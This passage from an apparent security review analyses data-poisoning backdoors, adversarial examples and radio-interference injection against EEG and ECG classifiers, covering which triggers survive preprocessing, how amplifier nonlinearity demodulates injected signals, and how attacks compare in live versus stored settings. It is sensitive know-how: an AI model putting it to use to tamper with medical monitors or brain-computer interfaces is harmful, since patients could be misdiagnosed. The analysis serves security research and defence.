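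An attacker may have no way of knowing which steps a developer will choose. *Same Brain, Different Prediction* (2026), a study of how preprocessing affects EEG classifiers, takes seven common either-or choices and runs all 128 combinations. One of the seven is whether to subtract the channel average, so an all-channel pulse would vanish in 64 of them. (This counts combinations. It doesn't mean that half of all developers subtract the average.)

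### What a filter leaves of the pulse

Filters work on frequencies, and a repeating pulse contains only certain ones. A train with period *T*, duty cycle *d* and amplitude *a* is the sum of a constant offset, *ad*, and a series of waves at the frequencies 1/*T*, 2/*T*, 3/*T* and so on, known as harmonics. The *k*-th harmonic has an amplitude of

(2*a*/π*k*) × |sin(π*kd*)|

For the main pulse in the journal version, *T* is 0.2 seconds and *d* is 10%, so the harmonics lie at multiples of 5 Hz:

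| Frequency (Hz) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude, as a share of pulse height | 20% | 19% | 17% | 15% | 13% | 10% | 7% | 5% | 2% | 0% |

The first null in the pulse's spectrum is at 1/(*dT*) = 50 Hz, which is also the mains frequency in much of the world. A mains notch filter at 50 Hz would therefore remove nothing from this pulse.

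The 4 to 40 Hz filter that the researchers used on motor imagery keeps the pulse train's first eight harmonics, which hold about 89% of its variance. The filter removes the offset and rounds off the corners, but leaves the pulses about as tall. A filter designed to remove the pulses would also have to remove activity around 10 and 20 Hz, which a motor imagery classifier relies on.

Other combinations of pulse and filter give very different results. The shares below assume ideal filters that keep every frequency from the lower cut-off to the upper one, inclusive.

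| Period | Duty cycle | Filter | Share of variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 10% | 4–40 Hz | 89% |
| 0.2 s | 5% | 4–40 Hz | 69% |
| 1 s | 10% | 4–40 Hz | 40% |
| 0.2 s | 10% | 8–30 Hz | 63% |
| 1 s | 20% | 8–30 Hz | 6% |

A shorter pulse has more of its strength at higher frequencies, so it loses more to the filter. A slower train has more of its strength below 4 Hz. The last row matches the pulse and filter that Jiang and colleagues' transfer-learning study used for motor imagery. If they had added the pulse before filtering, only about 6% of its variance, mostly from the pulses' sharp edges, would have reached the model. Yet EEGNet had an ASR of 96.6% on one of the motor imagery datasets when the samples to poison were chosen at random. A network might reach that rate using only the remaining edges, but the result also fits the suspicion, raised earlier by their slow sine wave,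 that they added the triggers after filtering.

The journal version is clearer on this point, because Meng and colleagues plot trials to which they added the pulse before down-sampling and filtering. The order matters because earlier adversarial attacks on EEG had to add their disturbance between the preprocessing and the classifier. Meng and colleagues consider this very difficult in a real system because the two may be integrated.

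Filters posed a greater risk to the attack in *Professor X*, a clean-label attack that hides its trigger in selected frequencies. *Professor X* filtered and down-sampled the poisoned data, trained EEGNet on the result, and compared the attack with and without the search's reward for spreading out the frequencies. The table gives the ASRs. The 30 Hz filter removed everything above 30 Hz, and the 20 Hz filter apparently removed everything below 20 Hz.

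| Task | Frequencies spread out? | No extra step | 20 Hz filter | 30 Hz filter | 25% down-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Yes | 85.7% | 82.9% | 89.2% | 90.8% |
| Emotion | No | 85.9% | 81.6% | 33.3% | 80.7% |
| Motor imagery | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Motor imagery | No | 100% | 100% | 25.0% | 99.0% |
| Seizure phase | Yes | 94.4% | 91.4% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Seizure phase | No | 25.0% | 86.4% | 25.0% | 24.9% |

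On emotion and motor imagery, the 30 Hz filter reduced the success of the version without frequency spreading to exactly the chance level. The search also favours high frequencies, and without the reward for spreading, it had evidently put the whole trigger above 30 Hz. An attacker who optimises only for concealment can end up with a trigger that one routine filter removes.

The seizure results are harder to trust. Without spreading, the attack failed even with no extra preprocessing but worked after the 20 Hz filter, so this row is weak evidence about the effect of filtering. With spreading, the three preprocessing results average 86.3%, but *Professor X* gives the average as 92.0%. It also calls the attack robust in all cases, although down-sampling lowered the result by almost 13 points on this task.

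For ECG, the closest test concerns adversarial examples. In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) attacked a classifier trained on the single-lead recordings of the 2017 PhysioNet challenge. They wanted to know whether a disturbance could work if it entered during the recording, but they lacked the equipment to test this, so they simulated the difficulties. While designing each disturbance, they removed its components below 0.05 Hz, where slow drift lies, and at the mains frequencies of 50 and 60 Hz. They then passed it through two filters common in ECG devices, a 0.05 Hz high-pass filter and a notch filter for mains hum, shifted it by a random amount and added it to ECGs they had not used to design it. They repeated the shift 200 times.

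With these filters, the disturbances produced the intended wrong class in at least 97.45% of cases for every pair of classes, even though they had to work on unfamiliar ECGs at an unknown moment. But the filters removed only very slow drift and two narrow frequency bands, which left almost the whole frequency range of the ECG for the disturbance. The disturbances also lasted the full 30 seconds, and success usually fell a lot when Chen and colleagues shortened them. The experiment shows that standard drift and hum filters are a weak barrier to a signal designed to get through them, but not that a short ECG trigger, such as the cosine wave that Chang and colleagues used, would get through the stronger filters that some monitors apply.

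### More elaborate cleaning

The journal version tested two techniques on EEGNet besides average re-referencing. The first, the surface Laplacian, brings out local activity. In its simplest form, it subtracts the average signal of an electrode's nearest neighbours from that electrode's own signal. A pulse shared by the whole neighbourhood cancels, just as a pulse shared by all channels does under average re-referencing. A pulse at a single electrode keeps its full size and leaves an inverted copy, a quarter as large, at each of four neighbours. If a cluster of electrodes is affected, the pulse cancels in the middle and remains around the edge.

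The second, artifact subspace reconstruction, first uses a clean stretch of EEG to measure how much the signal normally varies in different combinations of channels. When a combination later varies far more than normal, the software removes it and rebuilds the signal from the rest. The technique targets blinks, jaw clenching and other large disturbances. *Same Brain, Different Prediction* sets the cut-off at 20, roughly 20 times the normal spread. The strongest motor imagery pulse in the journal version was only half of one channel's spread, so a cut-off that high should not remove it.

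Meng and colleagues found that the techniques made little difference to the attack in most cases. But artifact subspace reconstruction lowered the attack success rate on error feedback, and all three techniques lowered it on P300 when the trigger was a chirp. The researchers don't explain either exception. The techniques significantly improved balanced classification accuracy on motor imagery, so a developer has a good reason to use them there, but shouldn't count on them to remove a backdoor. For the Laplacian, as for average re-referencing, it is unclear which channels had the trigger and when the researchers added it.

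Two other options in *Same Brain, Different Prediction* could remove a trigger. One discards trials with unusually extreme values, which would include poisoned samples if their pulses were large. The other replaces channels that don't match what their neighbours predict with an estimate from those neighbours. This could remove a trigger confined to a few channels, because a pulse missing from the neighbours would also be missing from the estimate. A small pulse would probably go undetected, though, because the main pulse, at half the signal's spread, adds only about 2% to a channel's variance.

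### Resampling and rescaling

Down-sampling could lose a short pulse that falls between two samples. Well-designed software prevents this by first removing the frequencies that the lower rate can't represent, which spreads the pulse over neighbouring samples. At 128 samples per second the limit is 64 Hz, which is above all the harmonics that a 40 Hz filter would keep, so down-sampling to that rate does no further damage to the pulse. It does make the pulses slightly unequal, because a period of 0.2 seconds is 25.6 samples and successive pulses fall at different positions between the sampling points.

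Normalisation subtracts a recording's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The strongest motor imagery pulse raises the standard deviation by about 1%, so normalisation shrinks the pulse by the same negligible amount. Normalisation has a larger effect on a live attack because it scales the pulse relative to the rest of the signal. If one person's EEG is twice as strong as another's, the same pulse at the electrodes is half as large in the model's input. On P300, EEGNet gave similar ASRs for pulses that differed in size by a factor of 2.5, a range that would cover this twofold difference. Some pipelines, including the P300 one, also clip extreme values, which limits how far an attacker can compensate by sending a stronger pulse.

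All the main pulse experiments in the journal version included down-sampling or a lower-rate copy of the data, a band-pass filter and normalisation, so these are the best-tested parts of the chain. In their other ECG attack, which edits a stored recording, Chen and colleagues kept the altered signal's mean at zero and its variance at one so that normalisation would not change it.

### One electrode, many ECG leads

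A 12-lead ECG comes from ten electrodes, one on each limb and six on the chest. The right leg electrode normally only reduces interference, and software or circuitry calculates the 12 leads from the other nine. R, L and F are the voltages at the right arm, left arm and left leg. The table shows what happens when an outside disturbance adds a voltage *v* to the left arm electrode alone.

| Lead | Calculation | Change |
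|---|---|---|
| I | L − R | +*v* |
| II | F − R | 0 |
| III | F − L | −*v* |
| aVR | R − (L + F)/2 | −*v*/2 |
| aVL | L − (R + F)/2 | +*v* |
| aVF | F − (R + L)/2 | −*v*/2 |
| V1 to V6 | chest electrode − (R + L + F)/3 | −*v*/3 |

A disturbance of 0.3 millivolts would therefore raise lead I by 0.3, lower lead III by 0.3 and lower every chest lead by 0.1, leaving only lead II unaffected.

These calculations restrict which triggers can exist outside a file. Lead II always equals lead I plus lead III, because (L − R) + (F − L) = F − R. An attacker who edits a pulse into lead II of a finished 12-lead file, and leaves the rest alone, creates a recording that no set of voltages on the body could produce. The same goes for an identical pulse *p* in all 12 leads, which is the ECG counterpart of the all-channel EEG pulse. Lead II would have to change by *p* and also by *p* + *p*, which is possible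 only if *p* is zero. (Such contradictions could also help a defender to spot edited files.)

A trigger in one chest lead is possible because a voltage at that lead's electrode affects no other lead. A more complicated trigger is also possible if the attacker can control several electrodes at once. Many ECG machines store only leads I, II and V1 to V6 and calculate the other four when needed. If an attacker edits lead II in such a file, the calculated leads will agree with it. But producing the same pattern on a body would take matching voltages at the left leg and all six chest electrodes.

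None of this protects a model from an attacker who edits both the training file and the recording to be diagnosed. It matters when the attacker poisons a training file but plans to trigger the backdoor through the electrodes. A model that learned a pulse in lead II alone may not respond to one that enters at the left leg, which appears in leads II, III and aVF and, inverted, in every other lead except lead I. The attacker could avoid this mismatch by first working out the pulse's effect on every lead, then poisoning the training data with the whole pattern. The mismatch can't occur in single-lead recordings, which Chang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used, so their results can't show how much it would matter in a hospital.

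EEG has a similar restriction in bipolar recordings, where each channel is the voltage difference between two neighbouring electrodes. A voltage at an electrode shared by two channels in a chain raises one channel and lowers the other by the same amount. The seizure recordings in *Professor X* are bipolar, and the attack altered half of their channels. Its search did not require the changes to be consistent with voltages at real electrodes, and did not need to, because the attack worked on files.

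### Movement and electrode contact

The people in these datasets blinked, moved and had imperfect electrode contacts, so the models learned their triggers amid real disturbances. But software added the trigger pulses to the recorded EEG at a chosen size. The pulses never passed through an electrode, so a loose contact that distorted the EEG did not affect them.

On a real body, electrode contact quality could affect a trigger much more than it affects the EEG. If one electrode on the same amplifier, with its input impedance of 100 megohms, dries out and rises from 5 to 50 kilohms, the brain signal from that electrode shrinks by less than 0.05%. But if the other electrode stays at 3 kilohms, the mismatch between them grows from 2 to 47 kilohms. The common interference that leaks in then grows more than 20-fold, far beyond the 2.5-fold range that EEGNet tolerated on P300. A trigger that relied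 on this leak could go from too weak to conspicuous within a day.

Movement adds to the problem by shifting the wires and contacts, so the trigger could change in size from one second to the next and differently in each channel. It also creates voltages that can mask a small pulse or lead the software to discard the trial. Randomly timing the pulse in poisoned samples prepares a model for unpredictable timing, and an attacker could similarly vary the pulse's size, sign and channels. The preprocessing tests by Meng and colleagues and in *Professor X* don't include changes of this kind. Simulating them in stored recordings would be an easy first step, but only a recording made through real electrodes, with the interference present, would show whether the simulation was realistic.

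## Has anyone injected signals into real EEG or ECG equipment?

At least four research groups have put false signals into working EEG or ECG equipment, three of them through the air. None used a backdoored model. *Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues, 2013) made an ECG machine display a heartbeat that wasn't there. *Brain-Hack* (Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma, 2023) used radio signals to take over three BCIs. *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms* (Hossen, Tu and Hei, 2023) studied how injected signals affect seizure detectors. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (Ono, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) sent false heartbeats through a wire.

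| Experiment | Route of the false signal | What it entered | Did the output come from a live recording? | Backdoored model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foo Kune and colleagues | Air, within 5 cm | ECG machine attached to a patient simulator | Yes | No |
| Armengol-Urpi and colleagues | Air, about 3 m | Three EEG devices | Yes | No |
| Hossen and colleagues | Air, 1.04 m | EEG electrodes on a watermelon | No | No |
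| Ono and colleagues | Wire | ECG circuit recording one person | Yes | No |

### How radio interference becomes a false brain wave

Brain and heart signals change slowly, and a recorder's short wires pick up slow signals poorly, so an attacker would need a lot of power to transmit a false brain wave at its own frequency. Radio waves get into the wires much more easily, but they alternate far too fast to show up in an EEG. The attacker can instead vary the strength of a radio wave to follow the shape of the false brain wave, as AM radio does with sound. A flaw in the amplifier then recovers the false brain wave.

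An ideal amplifier multiplies its input *v* by a constant *A*. Foo Kune and colleagues describe a real one, in its simplest form, as

output = *Av* + *Bv*²

where *B* is normally small. Suppose the wires pick up a radio wave whose strength follows 1 + *m*, where *m* is the false brain wave. The first term only makes the radio wave larger, and later filters remove it. The second term matters because a squared wave is never negative, so its ups and downs no longer cancel. Averaged over each fast cycle, it comes to

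(*B*/2)(1 + *m*)² = *B*/2 + *Bm* + (*B*/2)*m*²

The middle term is the false brain wave. It now lies in the same frequency range as real EEG, so a filter that removed it would also remove real brain activity. The converter can have a similar effect.

The last term is a distortion. If *m* is a sine wave at 10 Hz, *m*² contains an unwanted wave at 20 Hz. Hossen and colleagues saw similar impurities when they sent a 10 Hz sine wave. The EEG device recorded it with other frequencies mixed in, although they don't quantify the error.

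Under this simple formula, the narrow period pulse would keep its shape better than a sine wave. A train of rectangular pulses has only two levels, so *m*² also switches between two levels at the same moments. The pulses would change in height but not in shape or timing. Real circuits distort signals in other ways too, and none of the four experiments tested this pulse.

### False heartbeats on an ECG machine

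Foo Kune and colleagues connected an ECG machine to a patient simulator set to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes because the heart pumps almost no blood. They then transmitted a signal imitating a regular heartbeat. After one to two minutes, the machine reported a normal pulse of 66 beats per minute, and the false peaks were visible in part of the printout.

However, the conditions strongly favoured the attacker. The researchers had unplugged two of the leads from the simulator and put them within 5 centimetres of the transmitter. The waveform also only needed peaks that the machine could count, which is a much looser requirement than imitating a particular arrhythmia.

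This attack sent the false heartbeat at a real heartbeat's low frequency. When the researchers tried frequencies above 1 MHz, they measured more than 10 millivolts on the leads, about ten times the size of a heart signal, but nothing appeared on the ECG. Cardiac equipment usually filters the signal before amplifying it, which removes a radio wave before the amplifier's flaw can act on it. The effect described above therefore depends on the design of the device, so success against an EEG headset doesn't mean a hospital ECG machine is vulnerable in the same way.

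*Ghost Talk* is better known for its results on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. In open air, false signals sent from 1 to 2 metres away stopped pacemakers from pacing and made defibrillators deliver shocks. When the researchers put the devices and their leads in salt water to imitate the body, the range fell to less than 5 centimetres. According to Medical Xpress (2013), the researchers concluded that the body probably protects implants to a large degree. EEG and ECG electrodes get much less of this protection because they and their wires are outside the body.

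### Taking over a working BCI

Armengol-Urpi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that an outsider can control a BCI without direct access to its data. They attacked a research-grade, an open-source and a consumer EEG device with radio signals that the equipment picked up. They also made a virtual keyboard type any character they wanted, crashed a drone, and made a meditation program report false mental states. In their review of neurotechnology security, Bagley and colleagues report that the attack had a range of about three metres and worked through walls.

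The three results demonstrate different degrees of control. A single wrong command can crash a drone, and so can the loss of the right ones. A meditation program usually tracks the strength of a few brain rhythms over many seconds, so an attacker would only have to raise or lower that strength. Making a speller type a chosen letter is much harder because the false signal has to match one option among many, so it must have arrived accurately enough for the speller's software to classify it as the response to that letter. The paper's abstract reports success in each case but doesn't give success rates or say who or what was wearing the devices.

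The attack needed no backdoor because the researchers imitated brain activity that the BCI was built to recognise. This works well when the activity is simple. In some spellers, each letter flickers at its own rate and the software checks the EEG for that rate, so a plain wave at the right frequency would select the letter. Other responses are harder to imitate. Forging motor imagery, for example, would require different signals at different electrodes.

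*Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 80 studies of deliberate interference. It classes the known attacks on BCI electrodes, like those on cardiac leads, as disrupting a system rather than controlling it. It defines a controlling attack as one that forces the system into a state the attacker chose. Typing any letter the attacker wants seems to meet that definition, so the review probably understates what *Brain-Hack* achieved.

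### Seizure detectors and a watermelon

Hossen and colleagues studied how injected signals would affect a diagnostic model. They placed EEG electrodes on a watermelon, whose surface conducts electricity much as the scalp does, and the EEG device recorded interference that they transmitted from 1.04 metres away.

They rescaled the captured interference to a size comparable to the EEG in a public dataset from the University of Bonn and added it to the dataset's recordings on a computer. They then filtered the result to between 0.53 and 40 Hz and gave it to the models. They did not feed the live recording itself to a seizure detector.

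The rescaling skips one of the hardest parts of a physical attack, getting a signal of the right size into the amplifier. The experiment shows that a radio signal can produce recognisable waves in an EEG device, and that such waves can mislead a seizure detector if they are large enough. It doesn't show that the interference that reached the watermelon would have been the right size to mislead a detector monitoring a person. The brain signal and the interference also never passed through the same amplifier together.

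The dataset has 500 segments of 23.6 seconds each, 100 of them with seizures. The researchers trained five traditional models and a convolutional network on 375 segments and tested them on the other 125. The table gives the accuracies.

| Model | No injection | Sine wave, 10 Hz | Square wave, 10 Hz | Noise, 4–7 Hz | Noise in the alpha band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.2% | 47.2% | 50.4% | 67.2% | 94.4% |
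| Support vector machine | 99.2% | 28.8% | 24.0% | 27.2% | 97.6% |
| Decision tree | 97.6% | 88.0% | 81.6% | 61.6% | 84.8% |
| Random forest | 99.2% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 20.0% | 77.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.8% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 27.2% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional network | 99.2% | 36.8% | 25.6% | 20.0% | 21.6% |

The two noise columns show random noise limited to the frequencies of a natural brain rhythm. Hossen and colleagues found that such noise could do more damage than a sine wave even when it was smaller. It is also harder to remove because it has no distinctive frequency. But its effect varied a lot between models: alpha noise ruined the convolutional network's performance and barely affected two of the others.

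Nearly all of the errors were false alarms. A fifth of the test segments contained seizures, so the two scores of exactly 20% mean the model called every segment a seizure. This makes sense, because seizures usually appear as unusually strong activity and the interference adds to the signal's strength.

Hossen and colleagues also warn that an attack could make a system miss a real seizure, but their results give this only limited support. In the worst case, calculated from the published scores, the decision tree missed nine of the 25 test seizures when a 40 Hz sine wave was injected, compared with one when there was no injection. In most of the other tests, the models missed few seizures or none. Hossen and colleagues leave open for future work whether an attacker could design waves that produce a chosen error.

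### False heartbeats through a wire

Ono and colleagues ran their attack live on a person, with a model classifying the result, but they used adversarial examples rather than a backdoor. They designed two short waveforms, each meant to make a heartbeat classifier label any heartbeat as an arrhythmia. One imitated an early beat that starts in or near the upper chambers (the S class), and the other imitated an early beat from the lower chambers (the V class).

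The researchers tried to prepare these waveforms for real equipment. They kept them within the frequencies the ECG filter lets through, made them work at different positions within a heartbeat, and limited their height so the software wouldn't count them as extra beats. On stored heartbeats, the S waveform succeeded 65.4% of the time and the V waveform 56.2%.

They then recorded a healthy volunteer through a chest electrode for two minutes at a time, and added a waveform 40 times in each recording. They ran ten trials with each waveform and ten with none. The S waveform produced about five additional S beats per trial and the V waveform about three additional V beats, or roughly 12% and 8% of the injections. (A journal version of the study, *Adversarial Beats*, came out in January 2026, according to Waseda University's *A paper got accepted!* These figures are from the 2021 preprint.)

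Without injection, the classifier already mislabelled roughly 7.8% of the volunteer's normal beats, or about 12 per trial, so an increase of five could partly be ordinary variation. The three V beats are better evidence that the attack worked, because most of the errors without injection were S labels.

The physical and digital rates measure slightly different things, since the first is a net increase over an uninjected recording and the second is a share of altered heartbeats. Still, the gap is large, and the attacker in this experiment had several advantages that someone with a radio transmitter would lack:

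- The researchers designed the waveforms with full knowledge of the classifier.
- Their device measured the volunteer's ECG for five seconds before each burst, then matched the waveforms to the heart rate and the size of the signal.
- The false signal joined the ECG after the amplifier and just before the converter, so it never had to get through the electrodes, the amplifier's input or its common-mode rejection.

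Ono and colleagues attribute part of the loss to noise in the hardware and small errors in stretching the waveforms to fit each heartbeat. A waveform that landed on a tall peak could also change the height of the whole beat, and therefore how the classifier's software scaled it. They concede that the false signals were prominent enough to make a specialist who looked at the trace suspicious. They think the most likely attacker is a member of hospital staff with access to both the recorder and the details of the model.

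They also suggest that a dishonest manufacturer could build the injecting circuit into an ECG device and switch it on over a network, which they call "a type of backdoor". This hidden hardware would add adversarial examples to the signal without changing the classifier.

### How much distance matters

In open space, the voltage that a radio wave induces in a wire is inversely proportional to the distance from the transmitter. The false brain wave weakens faster because it comes from the squared term in the amplifier's output. Doubling the distance halves the voltage and reduces the false wave to a quarter of its size.

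This would make the size of a trigger hard to control. The P300 backdoor that Meng and colleagues built worked across a 2.5-fold range of pulse sizes. By this simple calculation, a signal at the top of that range at 1 metre would fall to the bottom of it at about 1.6 metres. Reflections from walls and furniture would change the size further.

Hossen and colleagues expect that stronger transmitters and more directional antennas would extend the range. That is reasonable in principle, but Jiang, Long and colleagues found that researchers studying deliberate interference often make this claim and have mostly not verified it. Most of the attacks they reviewed required the attacker to be close to the device or able to touch it. They also found that equipment can comply with the usual rules on interference and still be vulnerable to signals designed to affect it.

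### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have used a physically delivered trigger to activate a trained-in backdoor in an EEG or ECG model. Meng and colleagues left physical testing of their pulse to future work, and later EEG backdoor studies, including *Professor X*, also used stored data.

In their 2024 transfer-learning study, Jiang and colleagues call the pulse "practically feasible" because such interference could enter during recording, but they too added it on a computer. They also note that a trigger must be more controllable and repeatable than an ordinary artifact. The injection experiments have measured these two properties least.

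The 10 Hz square wave that Hossen and colleagues injected is a train of rectangular pulses with a period of 0.1 seconds, one of the periods that Meng and colleagues used for their trigger. So a signal much like the trigger has already travelled through the air into an EEG device. At close range, at least one backdoored model would probably respond to such a signal sometimes.

Existing results can't be combined to estimate how often a backdoored model would respond to an injected trigger. After rescaling, the square wave was large enough to make the clean convolutional network label 93 of the 100 seizure-free segments as seizures. If someone had backdoored that network with "seizure" as the target class and used this wave as the trigger, they could have reported an attack success rate of 93% even if the backdoor had done nothing.

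The same test would be much more informative if the target class were "no seizure". The clean network still recognised all 25 seizures with the square wave present, so if a backdoored network missed many of them, its training would be the cause.

A convincing experiment would poison a model with pulses added to stored data, preferably recorded on a different laboratory's equipment. It would then test the model on recordings made while one amplifier picked up both the interference and a person's EEG. As a control, a clean model would have to classify the same recordings. The researchers would also need to repeat the test on several people and after refitting the electrodes, and to report how much the trigger's size and shape varied between recordings.

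ECG research is further than EEG research from demonstrating a backdoor attack through real equipment. Nobody seems to have sent the cosine trigger that Chang and colleagues used through an electrode. The radio method failed on the one ECG machine in *Ghost Talk*, and the wired attack succeeded less than half as often on a volunteer as it did digitally. A backdoor trigger might survive physical injection better than an adversarial waveform if the attacker varied the trigger in the poisoned data, but this is still a hypothesis.

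## What does a backdoor give an attacker that other signal attacks do not?

Poisoning the training data looks like unnecessary work, since the injection experiments misled EEG and ECG systems without a backdoor. An attacker who can put signals into the electrodes could fake a heartbeat or a brain wave, as *Brain-Hack* did with three BCIs, and one inside the developer's or hospital's systems could change the model's answer directly.

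Whether the objection holds depends largely on whether the attacker can edit a stored recording or must act while the signal is arriving.

### Four constraints on a live attack

Wu and colleagues list four constraints that make many attacks on EEG systems hard to carry out in practice:

- Trial-specificity means that the attacker needs a new disturbance for every trial. A person's EEG differs each time they imagine the same movement, so a disturbance calculated for one trial may fail on the next.
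- Channel-specificity means that each channel needs its own disturbance. With the 56 channels of the error-feedback data, an attacker would have to deliver 56 different waveforms at once to electrodes that sit close together.
- Non-causality means that the attacker needs the complete trial before calculating the disturbance. The right change to the first few milliseconds may depend on what the brain does a second later, when it is too late to make that change.
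- Synchronisation means that the attacker has to know exactly when the trial starts.

These constraints give a backdoor an advantage only in a live attack. They hardly matter to someone editing a stored recording, who already has every channel from start to finish.

Wu and colleagues use the four constraints to compare seven attacks on BCIs, all from papers Dongrui Wu co-authored. Only the narrow period pulse (NPP) backdoor and a square-wave attack on visual spellers avoid all four, and the square-wave attack needs no backdoor. The constraints do not include the need for access to the training data, which is the requirement on which the backdoor does worst.

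### Attacks on spellers

In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked a P300 speller with a fixed disturbance they call a template. For each non-target response in the training data, they calculated the small change that would push the classifier fastest towards "target", then added these changes together. Because the attacker prepares the template in advance, they don't need to compute a new disturbance for each trial or have the whole trial's signal before altering it.

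An attacker who forces a speller to choose a letter by adding a template to the user's EEG still needs good timing. In the test data, a row or column flashed every 175 milliseconds, and each flashed 15 times before the speller chose a letter. The attacker had to add the template whenever the target letter's row or column flashed, or 30 times in 31.5 seconds, and success fell rapidly when the template arrived late. The attack worked more than 90% of the time on average for the two people tested, with a template that had less than 1% of the EEG's power. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The attacker also needed the classifier and some of the user's own EEG.

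Zhang and colleagues also attacked a speller based on steady-state visual evoked potentials (SSVEPs), the brain's response to a flickering image. Each of its 40 characters flickered at a different rate between 8 and 15.8 Hz. For six of the eight people tested, the templates made the speller select the researchers' chosen character 70% to 100% of the time. Under magnification, a template looked like a regular wave. It added a component to the EEG at the chosen character's flicker rate.

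The square-wave attack does this without the calculation. Wu and colleagues report that adding a square wave at a character's flicker rate made the speller choose that character almost 100% of the time, wherever in its cycle the wave began, so the attacker needs to know only that rate. The classifiers in this test don't learn from training data, so an attacker would have nothing to poison, and the objection is correct for spellers of this kind.

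### Attacks on ECGs and shared EEG models

An attacker who edits ECG files can also succeed without a backdoor. Chen and colleagues searched for changes that would make a model give a chosen diagnosis while keeping the trace's overall shape. They measured the smoothness of a change as the variance of *δ*ᵢ − *δ*ᵢ₋₁, where *δ*ᵢ is the change at point *i*. A low variance means the change doesn't add sudden spikes. When they combined this measure with a small penalty on the size of the change, every attempt succeeded, for all 12 pairs of original and target class. In a small sample, three cardiologists gave the altered ECGs the same diagnoses as the originals.

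*Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* reports a similar result. Smooth changes altered the network's diagnosis for 74% of the test ECGs that it had first classified correctly. Two specialists judged that an average of 246.5 of 250 altered ECGs still belonged to the same class as their originals. They correctly told altered ECGs from originals 62% of the time, compared with 95% when an older method was used, which left square-edged marks on the trace.

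Both ECG attacks require full knowledge of the model, which an outsider may struggle to get for a commercial product. An attacker who poisons the training data doesn't need that knowledge. This was a clear advantage of backdoors, but newer work on EEG has weakened it.

Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, attacked private EEG models that developers had built from a public encoder. An encoder is the part of a pre-trained model that turns a trial into a list of numbers summarising it. The attacker has the public encoder and 20 labelled trials per class, but never sees the private model or sends it a query. The attack has three steps:

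1. The attacker passes the labelled trials through the encoder and rescales the results, so that features that vary a lot within a class count for less.
2. They average the results for each class to get a typical example, called a prototype.
3. For a new trial, they calculate which direction to move each value to make the trial less like its own class and more like the others. They then move every value by a tenth of the signal's standard deviation.

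With general-purpose encoders, balanced accuracy fell by 22.9 percentage points on average. The average drop was 31.8 points when the developer kept the encoder fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, and 14.0 points when the developer retrained the whole model. One seizure detector with a fixed encoder, tested on new patients, fell from 65.4% to 7.2%. A fully retrained detector built from the same encoder fell only from 68.5% to 62.9%.

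The attack also worked when the labelled trials came from one person in a different motor imagery dataset, with an average drop of 16.7 points. So the attacker doesn't need examples from the developer's own laboratory.

Cong and colleagues tested the attack only on stored data. It needs the whole trial and its correct label, and produces a different change for each trial and channel. It is designed to cause any wrong answer rather than a particular one, although with two classes there is only one wrong answer. It is therefore a serious alternative to a backdoor for someone who can alter data before they reach the model, but not for someone who can only send interference to the electrodes.

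### How the attacks compare

"Yes" in the table means the attacker has to meet the requirement. The last column lists what they need besides a way to deliver the signal.

| Attack | New signal for each trial? | Different signal for each channel? | Whole trial in advance? | Exact start time? | Access to training? | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited ECG file (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | Only one channel | Yes | Yes | No | The model |
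| Public encoder (Cong and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The encoder and some labelled trials |
| Speller template (Zhang and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | Yes, especially for P300 | No | The model and some of the user's EEG |
| Simulated live ECG attack (Chen and colleagues) | No | Only one channel | No | No | No | The model |
| Square wave on an SSVEP speller | No | No | No | No | No | The character's flicker rate |
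| Faking the whole signal | No | Usually | No | Depends on the task | No | A convincing signal |
| NPP backdoor (Meng and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | Yes | Basic facts about the data |

The NPP attack works without knowledge of the trial's start time only if the poisoning used a random phase. An attacker who wanted a P300 speller to type a particular letter would still need timing information.

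Chen and colleagues simulated a live attack, tested with random shifts and ECG filters, that also avoids the four constraints. Backdoors are therefore not the only attacks that can avoid them, even outside flicker spellers. However, the attacker needed access to the model and usually had to disturb most of the 30-second recording. Chang and colleagues used a much shorter cosine trigger, but they added it only to files.

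### What the backdoor adds

A backdoor's main advantage is that the attacker can make the model give any chosen answer in response to a simple signal. In motor imagery, no single frequency corresponds to "right hand", and a convincing fake would also have to override what the person was really imagining. After successful poisoning, a train of pulses is enough to make the model output "right hand".

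In 2020 experiments by Meng and colleagues, adding a medium-strength pulse to P300 data produced an attack success rate of 0.65% when EEGNet was trained without poisoning and 97.57% with it. The pulse was too unlike a P300 to cause many errors in the clean model, so almost all of its effect came from the poisoned training data.

A trigger also leaves most of the original signal in place. Chen and colleagues point out that a hospital could catch someone who replaced a patient's whole ECG with another person's by comparing the new recording with earlier ones, because heartbeats are distinctive. A small trigger would be much less likely to fail that check. Adversarial examples also keep most of the signal, so this is an advantage only over replacing the whole recording.

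Spoofing is a better choice than a backdoor when the attacker wants to pass as someone else. Wu and colleagues describe attacks that transform one person's ECG to resemble another's, one of which needs as little as a single segment of the victim's ECG. Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, altered stolen EEG recordings until an identity check accepted them, without knowing how the check worked. Across six public datasets, their success depended heavily on the identification method and on what people were doing during the recording. These attacks need a recording from the victim but no access to the model's training.

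A backdoor planted by an insider at a model's developer may reach many hospitals that the insider could never break into, and it keeps working after the insider leaves the developer. Someone who can already change a hospital's diagnoses directly has little reason to build a backdoor for use in that hospital.

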